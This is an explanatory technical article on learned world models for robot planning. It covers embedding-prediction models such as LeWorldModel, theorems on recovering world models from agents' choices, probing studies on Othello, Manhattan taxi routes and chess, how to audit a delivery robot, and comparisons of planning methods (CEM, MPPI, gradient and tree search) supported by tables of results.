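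LeWorldModel needs only one extra loss term, SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread in every direction. Testing for this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so the training program projects a batch of embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each set of projections is from a bell curve. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections match the target distribution in every direction, the full distribution matches it too. Collapsed embeddings would project to a single point in every direction, far from a bell curve, so SIGReg penalizes them heavily.

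The bell curve is still an assumption, and some environments don't fit it. LeWorldModel did worst on the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms and two coordinates describe the whole state. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg was spreading this two-dimensional information over far too many dimensions. *Representation World Model* raises the more general concern that fixed assumptions like this may become restrictive as data and tasks grow.

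Avoiding collapse also doesn't ensure that the embeddings keep the information a task needs. Maes and colleagues measured LeWorldModel's surprise, the gap between what it predicted and what followed, when they altered a recording partway through. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place. It rose less when an object abruptly changed colour, and that rise was not statistically significant. Being more sensitive to position than to colour is reasonable for pushing blocks, but it could be dangerous on the footbridge, where a change of colour is the only visible sign of water.

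### Pixels or embeddings

LeCun argues for predicting embeddings with the example of leaves moving in the wind. Nobody can predict how each leaf will move, so a model that has to draw them uses capacity on a task that is both impossible and irrelevant. A model that predicts embeddings can leave those details out. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 LeCun argued that world models are needed because most information in the real world is far less predictable than language. His company, AMI Labs, is building them on JEPA.

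Xing and colleagues answer that dropping the decoder removes the only check against reality. With a decoder, the constant solution is no longer the best one, because the decoder can't redraw two different images from the same numbers. Embeddings also don't prevent errors from building up, since a JEPA rollout feeds its predictions back into the model like any other rollout. Terver and colleagues, who work on JEPAs, agree on this point. In their analysis, the errors grow exponentially with the number of steps.

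Xing and colleagues also offer a theorem. If decoding a latent state and encoding the result gives back the same state to within ε, then

embedding loss ≤ image loss + ε

A model that predicts images well would therefore predict embeddings well too, while a small embedding loss can hide large errors in the image. The inequality also requires that the encoder not stretch distances, a condition they don't list. If the encoder multiplies every embedding by 1,000 and the decoder divides by 1,000, the embedding loss grows a thousandfold while the image loss stays the same. Even with that condition, the theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because LeCun wants the loss to ignore some image errors. It matters whether those errors are in the leaves or the planks, and that depends on the encoder and the task.

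The two sides' positions are more similar than their slogans. Xing and colleagues insist only that the model should learn from pixels, not that a planner should work in them. Their design, *PAN* (2025), predicts latent states and uses a video generator to check them against observations. Dreamer takes broadly the same approach.

Direct comparisons tend to favour embeddings, mostly for their speed. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained an embedding predictor and a diffusion model on the same data, with predictors of about 0.8 billion weights each. The embedding predictor reached an average planning score of 59.4, against 48.0 for the diffusion model, and planned 13.9 times as fast. But the diffusion model also outputs embeddings, from the same frozen encoder. The test therefore compares predicting an embedding in one pass with reaching it by removing noise, and gives little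 evidence about predicting pixels. The diffusion model also ran with at most five denoising steps, because testing it with 50 would have taken about 25 days on eight processors.

Another set of results from Song and colleagues is more revealing. They trained several kinds of model without rewards and gave them the same five simulated tasks:

| Model | What it learns from | Average success |
|---|---|---|
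| DINO-WM | embeddings from a frozen, pretrained encoder | 62.3% |
| DreamerV3 | redrawing images | 30.2% |
| LeWorldModel | embeddings from its own encoder | 28.1% |
| IRIS | predicting image tokens | 26.0% |
| TD-MPC2 | its own latent states, without its usual rewards | 17.7% |

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel both predict embeddings, but LeWorldModel does no better on average than DreamerV3. DINO-WM's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from its encoder, which was pretrained on millions of images. Results also vary by task, with LeWorldModel far better than DreamerV3 at pushing a block (59% against 32%) but worse at both navigation tasks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 normally learn from rewards but had none here, so their scores don't show how well they can perform.

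A cleaner test would change only the training signal. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) comes close. It keeps Dreamer's recurrent design but trains the model to predict the next embedding instead of reconstructing images, and concludes that this makes the model stronger.

For someone building a robot now, practical matters may weigh more than any of this. animajumdar expects video models to dominate robotics for another two or three years, partly because film and social media companies pay for their development. A video model can also test an existing robot policy, which needs camera images as input and can't use embeddings from some other network. Over about five years, animajumdar would bet on JEPAs as a critical component, since planning minutes ahead in pixels looks both very hard and unnecessary. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) finds that the designs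 have been borrowing from each other since 2024, so many future systems may not fit neatly into one row of this table:

| What the model predicts | Output | Can a person read it? | Cost per prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Images or video | Yes, though a convincing video can still be wrong | High: a large network, often run several times per prediction | Objects appear, vanish or change shape |
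| Latent states that can redraw the image | A latent state and a reward | Yes, after decoding | Low in the recurrent versions, higher in Dreamer 4 | Small but important details disappear |
| Reward, value and policy | A few numbers per step | The scores, but not the reasons for them | Low | Wrong choices after the goal changes |
| Embeddings | A list of numbers, from 192 to tens of thousands | Only with a decoder or probe trained afterwards | Low to moderate, depending on the size of the embedding | Averages several possible outcomes; misses what the encoder left out |

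## Finding out what an agent without a separate model has learned

A robot that runs only a trained policy has no separate model to query. To find out whether its weights encode anything like a probability of falling, a tester has to study its choices, its mistakes, or its activations (the numbers its network computes while choosing an action).

The robot's choices between the road and the bridge reveal only the implied probability of a fall multiplied by the penalty for falling. Suppose the policy takes the length of the detour as an input, and on a wet day the robot takes the road if the detour is under 7 minutes and the bridge if it is longer. If crossing the bridge takes 5 minutes and a fall adds 100 minutes, the switch implies 5 + 100p = 7, so the robot acts as if the fall probability p were 0.02. But the 100 is the engineer's figure. If training penalised a fall by only 20 minutes,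 the same switch implies a p of 0.10, which is correct.

### Goals that only count

The proof in *General agents contain world models* avoids this problem by using goals that differ only in how likely they are to succeed. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent observes the full state, takes a goal as input and chooses actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

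The last assumption is that, for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The failure rate δ is 0 for a perfect agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of success must be at least 90% of the best achievable chance. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture.

Say a tester wants to know the probability p that a certain action, taken in a certain state, has a certain result. The tester lets the agent pursue either of two goals:

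- press the green button, then try the action n times and get the result at most k times
- press the red button, then try the action n times and get the result more than k times

After each try the agent has to return to the starting state. It can't influence how the tries turn out, so the best it can do is press the button for the likelier goal. With a true probability of 0.3 and 100 tries, the chances are:

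| k | At most k times | More than k times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 37.7% | 62.3% | Red |
| 29 | 46.2% | 53.8% | Red |
| 30 | 54.9% | 45.1% | Green |
| 31 | 63.3% | 36.7% | Green |

A perfect agent switches from red to green at k = 30, the median number of results. The algorithm subtracts half a step and returns 29.5/100, or 0.295. Any true probability from about 0.296 to 0.306 would give the same switch, so subtracting the half step makes this estimate slightly too low. An agent with a δ of 0.1 must also switch at 30, because at both 29 and 30 the worse goal's chance of success is less than 90% of the better goal's. With a δ of 0.5, the agent must switch between 28 and 32.

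The guarantee that covers every case is looser. With n tries, which make a goal of depth 2n + 1,

|estimate − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. On the wet bridge, where p is 0.10, a hundred tries with a perfect agent guarantee an error of at most 0.03, just enough to keep the estimate from falling below 0.07, where the better route changes.

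The proof works poorly for rare results. If p is 0.001, a perfect agent presses green even at k = 0, because a hundred tries will probably produce no such result. The proof's estimate of p is then zero. An agent can therefore be competent at this depth without distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand result from one that never happens, which is a worry if the rare result is a fall.

The researchers tried a simpler version of the queries in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At the greatest depth, the mean error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. The queries worked even though every agent violated the competence assumption by failing completely on some goals. But these agents were built to plan with a model learned from the recorded steps. The experiment therefore shows that the queries can extract a model from an agent that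 has one, but not whether an agent trained only to act would acquire one.

### Random agents, hidden states and single transitions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem, which already allowed random environments, to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the full state. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that presses each of two buttons half the time always has at least half the best achievable chance of success, and we can't learn anything from its choices.

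The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The agent only has to get its first choice right, because there is no time limit and after pressing the button it can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes points out that an agent that is perfect at goals phrased in terms of its observations may not need the transition probabilities. A robot with a camera learns from goals of that kind, so the result gives little reason to expect a model of friction in its weights.

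Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The tester can ask the agent to choose between getting the result on a single try and not getting it on s tries in a row. With p = 0.3, three misses in a row have a chance of 34% and four have a chance of 24%, so a perfect agent chooses the misses when s = 3 and the single try when s = 4. From those two choices alone, the tester can place p between 0.276 and 0.318.

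Requiring competence at every goal is a lot to ask. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent is imperfect and acts only on the current state and goal, no failure rate below 1 holds for it at every depth. They instead certify one transition at a time, with goals that depend on that transition alone. For p = 0.3 and 100 tries, the guaranteed errors work out as follows:

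| Failure rate δ | *General agents contain world models* | Cifuentes, random agents | Lu and colleagues, one transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

The certificate for a single transition is much tighter than the original guarantee when the agent is nearly perfect on that transition, but looser when δ is 0.2. To issue it, the tester must already have the true probability or a good estimate of it, so testers can use the method to check an agent's knowledge against known facts but can't use it to learn new ones.

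Lu and colleagues tested the certificates in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took nearly the best route to both, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check. Here too, the agent planned with a model estimated from random walks.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes that a sufficiently general agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. *General agents contain world models* makes clear that the theorem doesn't establish that anything inside the agent computes with them. For example, an agent could use a table with 101 rows that lists the right button for each k from 0 to 100. The change of button at row 30 reveals the probability, even though the table doesn't predict or simulate anything.

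The theorem also doesn't apply to narrow agents. A delivery robot that accepts only addresses as goals can't be given the goal of crossing a bridge a hundred times and falling at most thirty times. By a second theorem in the same paper, nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from agents that are only good at goals they can reach in one step. Such an agent only has to rank its actions, so it may reliably choose the road because falls are less likely there, without storing a probability of falling for either route. Agents trained for a single longer task are somewhere in between. As with value-equivalent models, many wrong models may be compatible with good performance on one goal.

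So whether a particular trained network holds a usable model is a question for experiments.

### Othello boards and Manhattan streets

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello games, with no picture of the board. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the contents of each square from the network's activations, and found that it could recover the board. Li's team and others also argued that the network used this representation of the board, because when they edited the activations to represent a different position, the network's moves changed to match.

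Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed how much such tests can miss. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. The model trained on shortest routes did very well on the usual checks. Nearly all its turns were legal, a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest.

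The researchers then compared different routes that led to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route, but this one scored only 0.10 out of 1. They also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to the destination. The table gives the share of trips that stayed valid:

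| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The first model was trained on shortest routes, which rarely include side streets. The model trained on random walks had data that covered those streets, but its training set was also about forty times as large.

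Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each model's directions. The best-known picture, with streets at impossible angles that would need flyovers, comes from the random-walk model. Directions from the true map with the same rate of random errors gave a far more accurate drawing, so a few slips don't explain the incoherence. The model still rerouted successfully when detours changed half its turns. An incoherent map therefore gives a tester a reason to look for failures, while tests with detours show how common they are.

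### From Kepler to Newton

A better test of whether a network has learned the underlying state is to give it a new task that depends on that state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict paths accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on the planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned this task quickly. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems.

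One general method tests the network on many small artificial tasks. In a board game, the tester assigns a 0 or 1 to each position at random, trains the network on a few examples, and checks whether it gives the same answer for different move lists that lead to the same position. Othello models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, not by the board itself. This grouping is enough to choose a legal move, but it is a poor basis for planning ahead because two boards with the same legal moves can develop very differently.

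*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to the network's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was too imprecise to give accurate distances, so it couldn't represent a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up.

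What the new network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have, but with only the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces. Either is enough to predict the path of an undisturbed planet. If an agent can fire a thruster, only the forces help, because after firing, the old ellipse no longer describes the path.

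### Boards that don't affect the move

Chess provides the most direct evidence that a network can hold information without using it. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on up to 16 million games. The models with the largest training sets predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Each model then played against an opponent designed only to make it play an illegal move. The opponent always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

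None of the 24 models was fully reliable, and most made an illegal move in nearly every game. The model trained with the standard method on 16 million human games did far better, failing in about 38% of games. But it failed in 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves, which produce positions unlike those in its training data. Many models also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. These models can't have been relying on the rules of chess alone, because the rules are the same after move 150.

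Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to recover the board from the network's activations. In one attack, the opponent chose moves that made the probe as wrong as possible, which should have caused illegal moves if the network relied on the board that the probe recovers. The attack was often less effective than random play. When the model trained on human games played an illegal move under this attack, the move was also illegal on the probe's board in 81% of cases. In those cases, the network played the move even though its activations contained the information that should have ruled it out.

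The chess result doesn't refute the Othello results, since the networks may work differently. The chess probes also covered only the last layer. An earlier layer might use its representation of the board to prepare a move, leaving a copy in the last layer that no longer affects anything.

### Auditing the delivery robot

An auditor of the delivery robot can use all of these methods, but each has its own blind spots.

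An auditor can vary the detour and record where the robot switches without access to its weights. But an auditor who doesn't know how training penalised a fall can't tell a low estimate of the danger from a low penalty. The counting goals solve that problem only for an agent that can take them as goals. Choices can also understate what an agent has learned, because an agent with a good model may plan badly. Fitting a model to a poor agent's choices is even less reliable. Lu and colleagues prove that one can construct a false world in which the same behaviour looks competent. The auditor can ask a language model for the probability of a fall, but the answer is also behaviour, and the model may output 0.10 and still choose as if the probability were 0.02. Giving such an agent a simulator as a tool doesn't help if the agent never runs it.

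If the weights are available, the auditor can record activations on wet and dry planks and train a probe to tell them apart. A simple probe may miss information stored in a complicated form, while a powerful one may compute the answer itself from raw image features. The auditor should then edit the activations from "dry" to "wet" and see whether the robot takes the road. If it still crosses, it isn't using the information the probe detected, at least not in that layer. Comparing the probe's results with the robot's behaviour also helps. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) does this for language models trained on valid plans, combining probes with a check of whether the models assign low probability to invalid actions.

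Changing the environment is the most direct test. The auditor can wet the planks, block the road halfway, or start the robot somewhere it has never been. A failure shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the robot's knowledge or in how it uses that knowledge to choose actions. How much a pass reveals depends on which changes the auditor thought to try. It is worth searching for failures deliberately, because the standard chess model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal reply in 11% of games against random moves and in 38% against the targeted opponent. That search needed the exact rules of chess and the model's probabilities for every move. To run a similar search for a bridge, the auditor would need a simulator accurate enough to use in place of the rules.

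By that point the builder has most of what a planner needs. If a fall is expensive and the audit leaves doubts, letting the robot plan with that simulator may be simpler than continuing to look for a model in its policy.

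## Searching for a plan and scoring its predicted outcome

A robot with a model still has to decide which actions to try in it. If it can move in five ways at each of ten steps, there are nearly 10 million possible plans, and real wheel speeds vary continuously, which allows even more. A planner therefore needs a search method that finds good plans after testing only a small share of them, and a score that ranks the predicted outcomes correctly. In several experiments from 2026, failures that a builder might have blamed on the model were traced to the score or the search.

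### Sampling and narrowing

The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples plans at random, keeps the best-scored ones, called the elites, and samples again around them. Suppose the delivery robot has only one number to choose, the speed at which it rolls onto the wet planks before locking its wheels, and it should stop 1 metre further on. With a friction of 0.2, the model predicts that it will slide v²/3.92 metres. The score is the distance between that and 1 metre, so lower is better. The planner starts from a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.7, draws six speeds and keeps the best two:

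| Round | Speeds tried | Predicted miss in metres | Elites | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.1 | 0.98, 0.84, 0.69, 0.50, 0.35, 0.12 | 1.6, 2.1 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3 | 0.43, 0.26, 0.17, 0.08, 0.02, 0.35 | 1.9, 2.0 | 1.95 | 0.05 |

After two rounds the planner returns 1.95, which the model predicts will stop the robot 3 centimetres short. The exact answer is 1.98. Like many planners, this one returns the mean of the last elites without scoring it, and here the mean is slightly worse than 2.0, which the planner did score. Averaging can cause larger errors when a plan has many numbers. If one elite takes the robot to the left of a tree and another takes it to the right, following their mean would make the robot hit the tree.

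CEM needs only a score for each plan, so it works with any model, including a game engine or a physics simulator. Its main drawback is the number of rollouts it needs. A common setting for embedding models is 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts per decision. The planner can run the plans within a round in parallel, but it must run the rounds in sequence. Using too few plans can make the search fail. In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) tried several settings on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block into place. CEM solved none of 50 problems with 30 plans in each of 10 rounds, 43 with 300 plans in each of 10 rounds, and 46 with 300 plans in each of 30 rounds. Maes and colleagues note that CEM isn't guaranteed to find the best plan and becomes harder to apply as the number of action dimensions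 grows.

An early mistake also affects later rounds, because the first elites determine where the planner searches next. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, measured this on a simulated walker and cheetah. They executed all 256 first-round candidates from the same saved state and gave CEM the 32 that performed best as its first elites. The model still did all the later ranking. This lowered the real cost of the plan CEM finally selected in all 12 combinations of task and training run.

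Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses every sample instead of a few elites. It gives each plan a weight and averages:

weight = exp( −(cost − lowest cost) / λ )

The temperature λ sets how much more weight the best plans get in the average. For the six speeds in the first round above, a λ of 0.1 gives a weighted mean of about 2.0, close to the right answer. A λ of 1 gives about 1.4, because the poor samples still carry a lot of weight. In the standard form that *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) describes, the planner averages once per time step, executes the first action, and shifts the rest of the plan forward to start the next step. It carries the mean over but resets the spread, so it keeps exploring. This makes MPPI convenient for fast control, where the best plan changes little between steps. Like CEM, it needs one rollout per sample,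 and a badly chosen λ can lead to poor plans.

### Following the gradient

If the model is a neural network, software can compute how a small change in each action would affect the score, and the planner can adjust all the actions at once to improve it. When the score is the squared distance from the mark and the step size is 0.5, the planner changes the braking robot's speed from 1.6 to 1.88 and then to 1.98, which stops it within a centimetre of the mark. This takes two gradient calculations instead of twelve rollouts, and the reduction can be much larger for a plan with a hundred numbers.

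The planner only learns about plans close to its current one. If a wall stands between the robot and its goal, any small change that leads toward the door first moves the robot further from the goal, so the score gets worse and the planner keeps its current plan. Terver and colleagues found this split when they compared methods on several tasks. A gradient method called Adam did best on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks where the arm can usually head straight for its goal. Gradient methods did very poorly on mazes and Push-T, and CEM was the best choice overall.

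Over long rollouts, the gradient can also become unstable because it has to pass back through every predicted step. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, mostly avoid this by adjusting the intermediate states as well as the actions. The planner starts with a guessed path, checks all its steps in parallel, and changes the states and actions until each step agrees with the model. Adding random noise to the states helps it get out of dead ends. They report success rates up to 10% higher than other planners' in less than half the time.

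A planner can also combine the two approaches by using CEM to find good candidates and gradients to refine the best few. Cai and colleagues tested this on 52 trained models, giving plain CEM extra samples to match the refinement's computation. On the ten models where refinement had improved the predicted score most, it raised the total reward per episode by an average of 67.8 points, compared with 0.2 on the other 42. Refinement also took 41 milliseconds per decision, against 8 for CEM, because gradient steps can't run in parallel. Refinement seems worth trying for bodies with many joints, where the largest gains occurred, but hard to justify elsewhere.

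### Growing a tree

CEM and gradient methods adjust whole plans, whereas tree search builds plans one step at a time and can return to an earlier step to try a different action. Planners for board games mostly use Monte Carlo tree search. The planner follows moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried until it reaches the edge of the tree. It then adds a new position, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update the average value of every move along the path. This suits games because each position has a limited number of legal moves. It is harder to apply to continuous actions, such as setting a wheel speed, because they can take any value in a range.

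For continuous actions, Gao and colleagues borrowed two methods from classical robotics. One picks a random target state, finds the nearest state in the tree and extends it with a sampled action. The other, KPIECE, divides a simplified map of the states into cells and extends the tree from cells it has barely explored. Both can follow a path that temporarily leads away from the goal. In the table, KPIECE is followed by a short CEM search that smooths the plan. Every planner used DINO-WM, the embedding model with a frozen image encoder, and was tested on 50 problems per task. The times are medians over solved problems.

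| Task | CEM | MPPI | Monte Carlo tree search | KPIECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 50 solved, 16.1 s | 49, 4.6 s | 48, 10.0 s | 49, 2.4 s |
| Wall with one door | 44, 1.6 s | 36, 5.1 s | 43, 1.2 s | 45, 0.4 s |
| Push-T | 46, 13.3 s | 45, 13.7 s | 31, 3.1 s | 49, 3.4 s |
| Rope | 23, 28.7 s | 10, 36.9 s | 24, 4.8 s | 25, 2.1 s |

The success rates are close in most rows, so the tree planners' main advantage is speed. A tree search can stop as soon as it reaches the goal, while CEM always completes its rounds. On a real robot arm pushing a cube, the best tree planner solved 29 of 30 problems and CEM solved 23. Most of the difference came from ten problems where the arm had to move around the cube before pushing it. The tree planner solved 9 of these and CEM solved 5, though ten problems is a small sample. However, the tree planner's median planning time over all 30 problems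 was slightly longer than CEM's.

### Doing the search in advance

Dreamer does its search during training. The policy starts from latent states encoded from the recordings and chooses actions inside the model for a number of steps. Dreamer adds up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the last state, then adjusts the policy to raise that total. The trained policy acts without simulating future steps, so it is the natural choice when the task stays the same and requires many decisions a second.

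A learned planner still checks its plan against the model but has learned how to improve it. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes RP1, which starts with a plan of zeros. At each step it simulates the plan, computes the score and its gradient, and passes all three to a network that outputs a better plan. RP1 needs 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. CEM can run many of its rollouts in parallel, so RP1 was only 13 times as fast when one planner had the processor to itself. It was 67 times as fast when 50 planners shared the processor.

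In a task where an arm moves a cube, RP1 succeeded in 92.7% of episodes and CEM in 80.0% when both used a learned score. Doing nothing succeeded in 56%, so RP1 solved roughly 83% of the episodes that required action and CEM roughly 55%. But RP1 needs retraining for each world model and each distance to the goal. Sommer and Schilling also did not compare it with a policy like Dreamer's.

### When a small distance is a bad score

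Training a model to predict embeddings accurately doesn't make the distance to the goal's embedding a meaningful score. Suppose the robot is at (0, 0) in a two-number embedding, with goal A at (1, 0) and goal B at (0, 2), so A is nearer. If the encoder and predictor both multiplied the first number by 3, every prediction would be as accurate as before, but A would be at distance 3 and B still at 2, so B would be nearer. Sommer and Schilling prove a general version of this result.

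The practical effect is clearest in TwoRoom, where an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in the next room. A spot just behind the wall is close in a straight line but a long way by the route through the door. In Sommer and Schilling's tests with LeWorldModel and goals 100 steps away, CEM succeeded in 13.3% of episodes with embedding distance and in 73.0% with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal. But in a task with a two-jointed arm, where embedding distance already worked well, a learned score lowered CEM's success rate from 98.7% to 88.0%.

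*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) also studies LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, where planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. The paper concludes that the model was already adequate and that the failures came from the score used to evaluate plans.

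### Executing the plans the search rejected

A success rate doesn't reveal whether the score picked well, because nobody sees what the rejected plans would have done. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found out by executing them. They took the published DINO-WM and JEPA-WM models without changing a weight, and ran 144 episodes on each of four simulated tasks. In each episode they executed four sets of 64 candidate plans from the same starting state: CEM's first round, its last round, recorded actions and simple hand-built sequences. For the closed-loop tests on three of the tasks, they also executed every candidate from the last round of CEM. A small search had 5 rounds of 64 plans, and the full search had the usual 30 rounds of 300. The table gives success rates in per cent for JEPA-WM:

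| Task and search | Some final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate | Random candidate | One plan, no replanning | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze, full | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| Push-T, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Push-T, full | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Wall, small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
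| Wall, full | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

On PointMaze, where a force moves a ball through a maze, the small search found a successful plan in 130 of 144 episodes, but the score ranked a successful plan first in only 81. After the full search, the top-scored plan did no better than a random one from the last round. The score was still useful during the search. It guided all 30 rounds, and a random plan remaining after the full search succeeded more than twice as often as one remaining after the small search. By the end, the candidates were so alike that the score no longer separated better plans from worse ones, although on PointMaze choosing correctly would still have raised success by 16 points.

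To measure the ranking itself, Zhang and Li gave each executed plan a true cost, its final distance from the goal divided by the distance that counts as success. A cost below 1 is a success. Over all episodes,

normalised regret = Σ (cost of the top-scored plan − cost of the best plan) / Σ (average cost − cost of the best plan)

Normalised regret is 0 if the planner always picks the best plan and averages 1 if it picks at random. If an episode has four candidates with costs of 0.5, 1.1, 1.4 and 3.0, the average cost is 1.5 and a random pick has an expected regret of 1.0. If the score ranks the candidate with a cost of 1.1 first, the regret is 0.6, and dividing by 1.0 gives a normalised regret of 0.6. JEPA-WM's normalised regret was about the same in the last round of the small search, at 0.61 on PointMaze and 0.58 on Push-T. In the first round, when the candidates still differed widely, it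 was 0.39 and 0.31.

These errors could come from the prediction or from the distance. Zhang and Li separated the two by encoding the image that each plan actually led to and scoring that instead of the predicted embedding. On PointMaze the normalised regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all the error came from the prediction. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. With a perfect predictor, the planner would still have chosen about as badly among those candidates, because embedding distance doesn't capture the small differences in the block's position and angle that decide success. A builder should therefore work on the predictor for PointMaze and on the score for Push-T. Improving the score may be hard. Zhang and Li trained two replacements that ranked fixed sets of plans better, but neither raised the success rate.

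### What replanning repairs

With the full search, replanning after every sixth of the plan raised success on PointMaze from 77.1% to 91.0%, but added only 0.7 points on Push-T. In PointMaze, each new search starts from the ball's observed position and gives the planner another chance to choose well. A bad choice does little harm there because the ball can roll back.

Replanning also uses computation that could otherwise improve a single plan. When Zhang and Li gave both approaches the same total number of rollouts on Push-T, one thorough search solved 70 of 144 episodes and replanning with small searches solved 52. Replanning did better on PointMaze, where it reached 89.6% with small searches that used about a fifth of the rollouts of one full search.

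Most of these differences don't show up in the success rate with replanning. On PointMaze it was about 90% with either search, even though the score missed more than a third of the available successes with the small search. Zhang and Li recommend also reporting success without replanning and a direct measure of the ranking. They tested two related models, both in simulation because executing every candidate from exactly the same state requires an environment that can be reset.

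### Targets beyond the end of the rollout

A planner with a short horizon may not reach its goal in any rollout. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far away a target can be before the score stops being useful. They took moments from expert demonstrations of simulated robot-arm tasks and compared the expert's next actions at each moment with 100 random alternatives. The model predicted five steps for each action sequence, and they scored the sequence by how close any predicted state came to the expert's state a given number of steps later. The *plannable range* is the largest number of steps tested at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random alternatives scored better than the expert's actions.

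Models built on five different encoders had ranges of 5 to 10 steps, while the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. A predictor 81 times as large made better predictions but had the same range. Training one model on its own five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended its range from 5 to 10 steps, and training on longer rollouts did not extend it further.

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the real simulator and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from their targets. With five-step rollouts, the success rate was 92% for targets 5 steps away and 41% for targets 20 steps away. The learned model reached 40% at 20 steps, so perfect prediction added only one percentage point at that distance. A hand often has to move around an object before grasping it, and a five-step rollout that ends halfway round scores no better than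 one that goes nowhere.

Longer rollouts and nearer targets both helped. These are success rates over 16 tasks, with V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder:

| Rollout | Target | New observations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Final goal | Only at the start | 23% |
| 5 steps | Final goal | After every step | 30% |
| 30 steps, six times the computation | Final goal | Only at the start | 36% |
| 30 steps, same computation as 5 | Final goal | After every step | 47% |
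| 30 steps, six times the computation | Final goal | After every step | 52% |
| 5 steps | Subgoal 5 steps ahead | After every step | 76% |

Feedback added 7 points with short rollouts and 16 with long ones. New observations correct the planner's estimate of the arm's position, but they don't help it compare plans that all end far from the goal.

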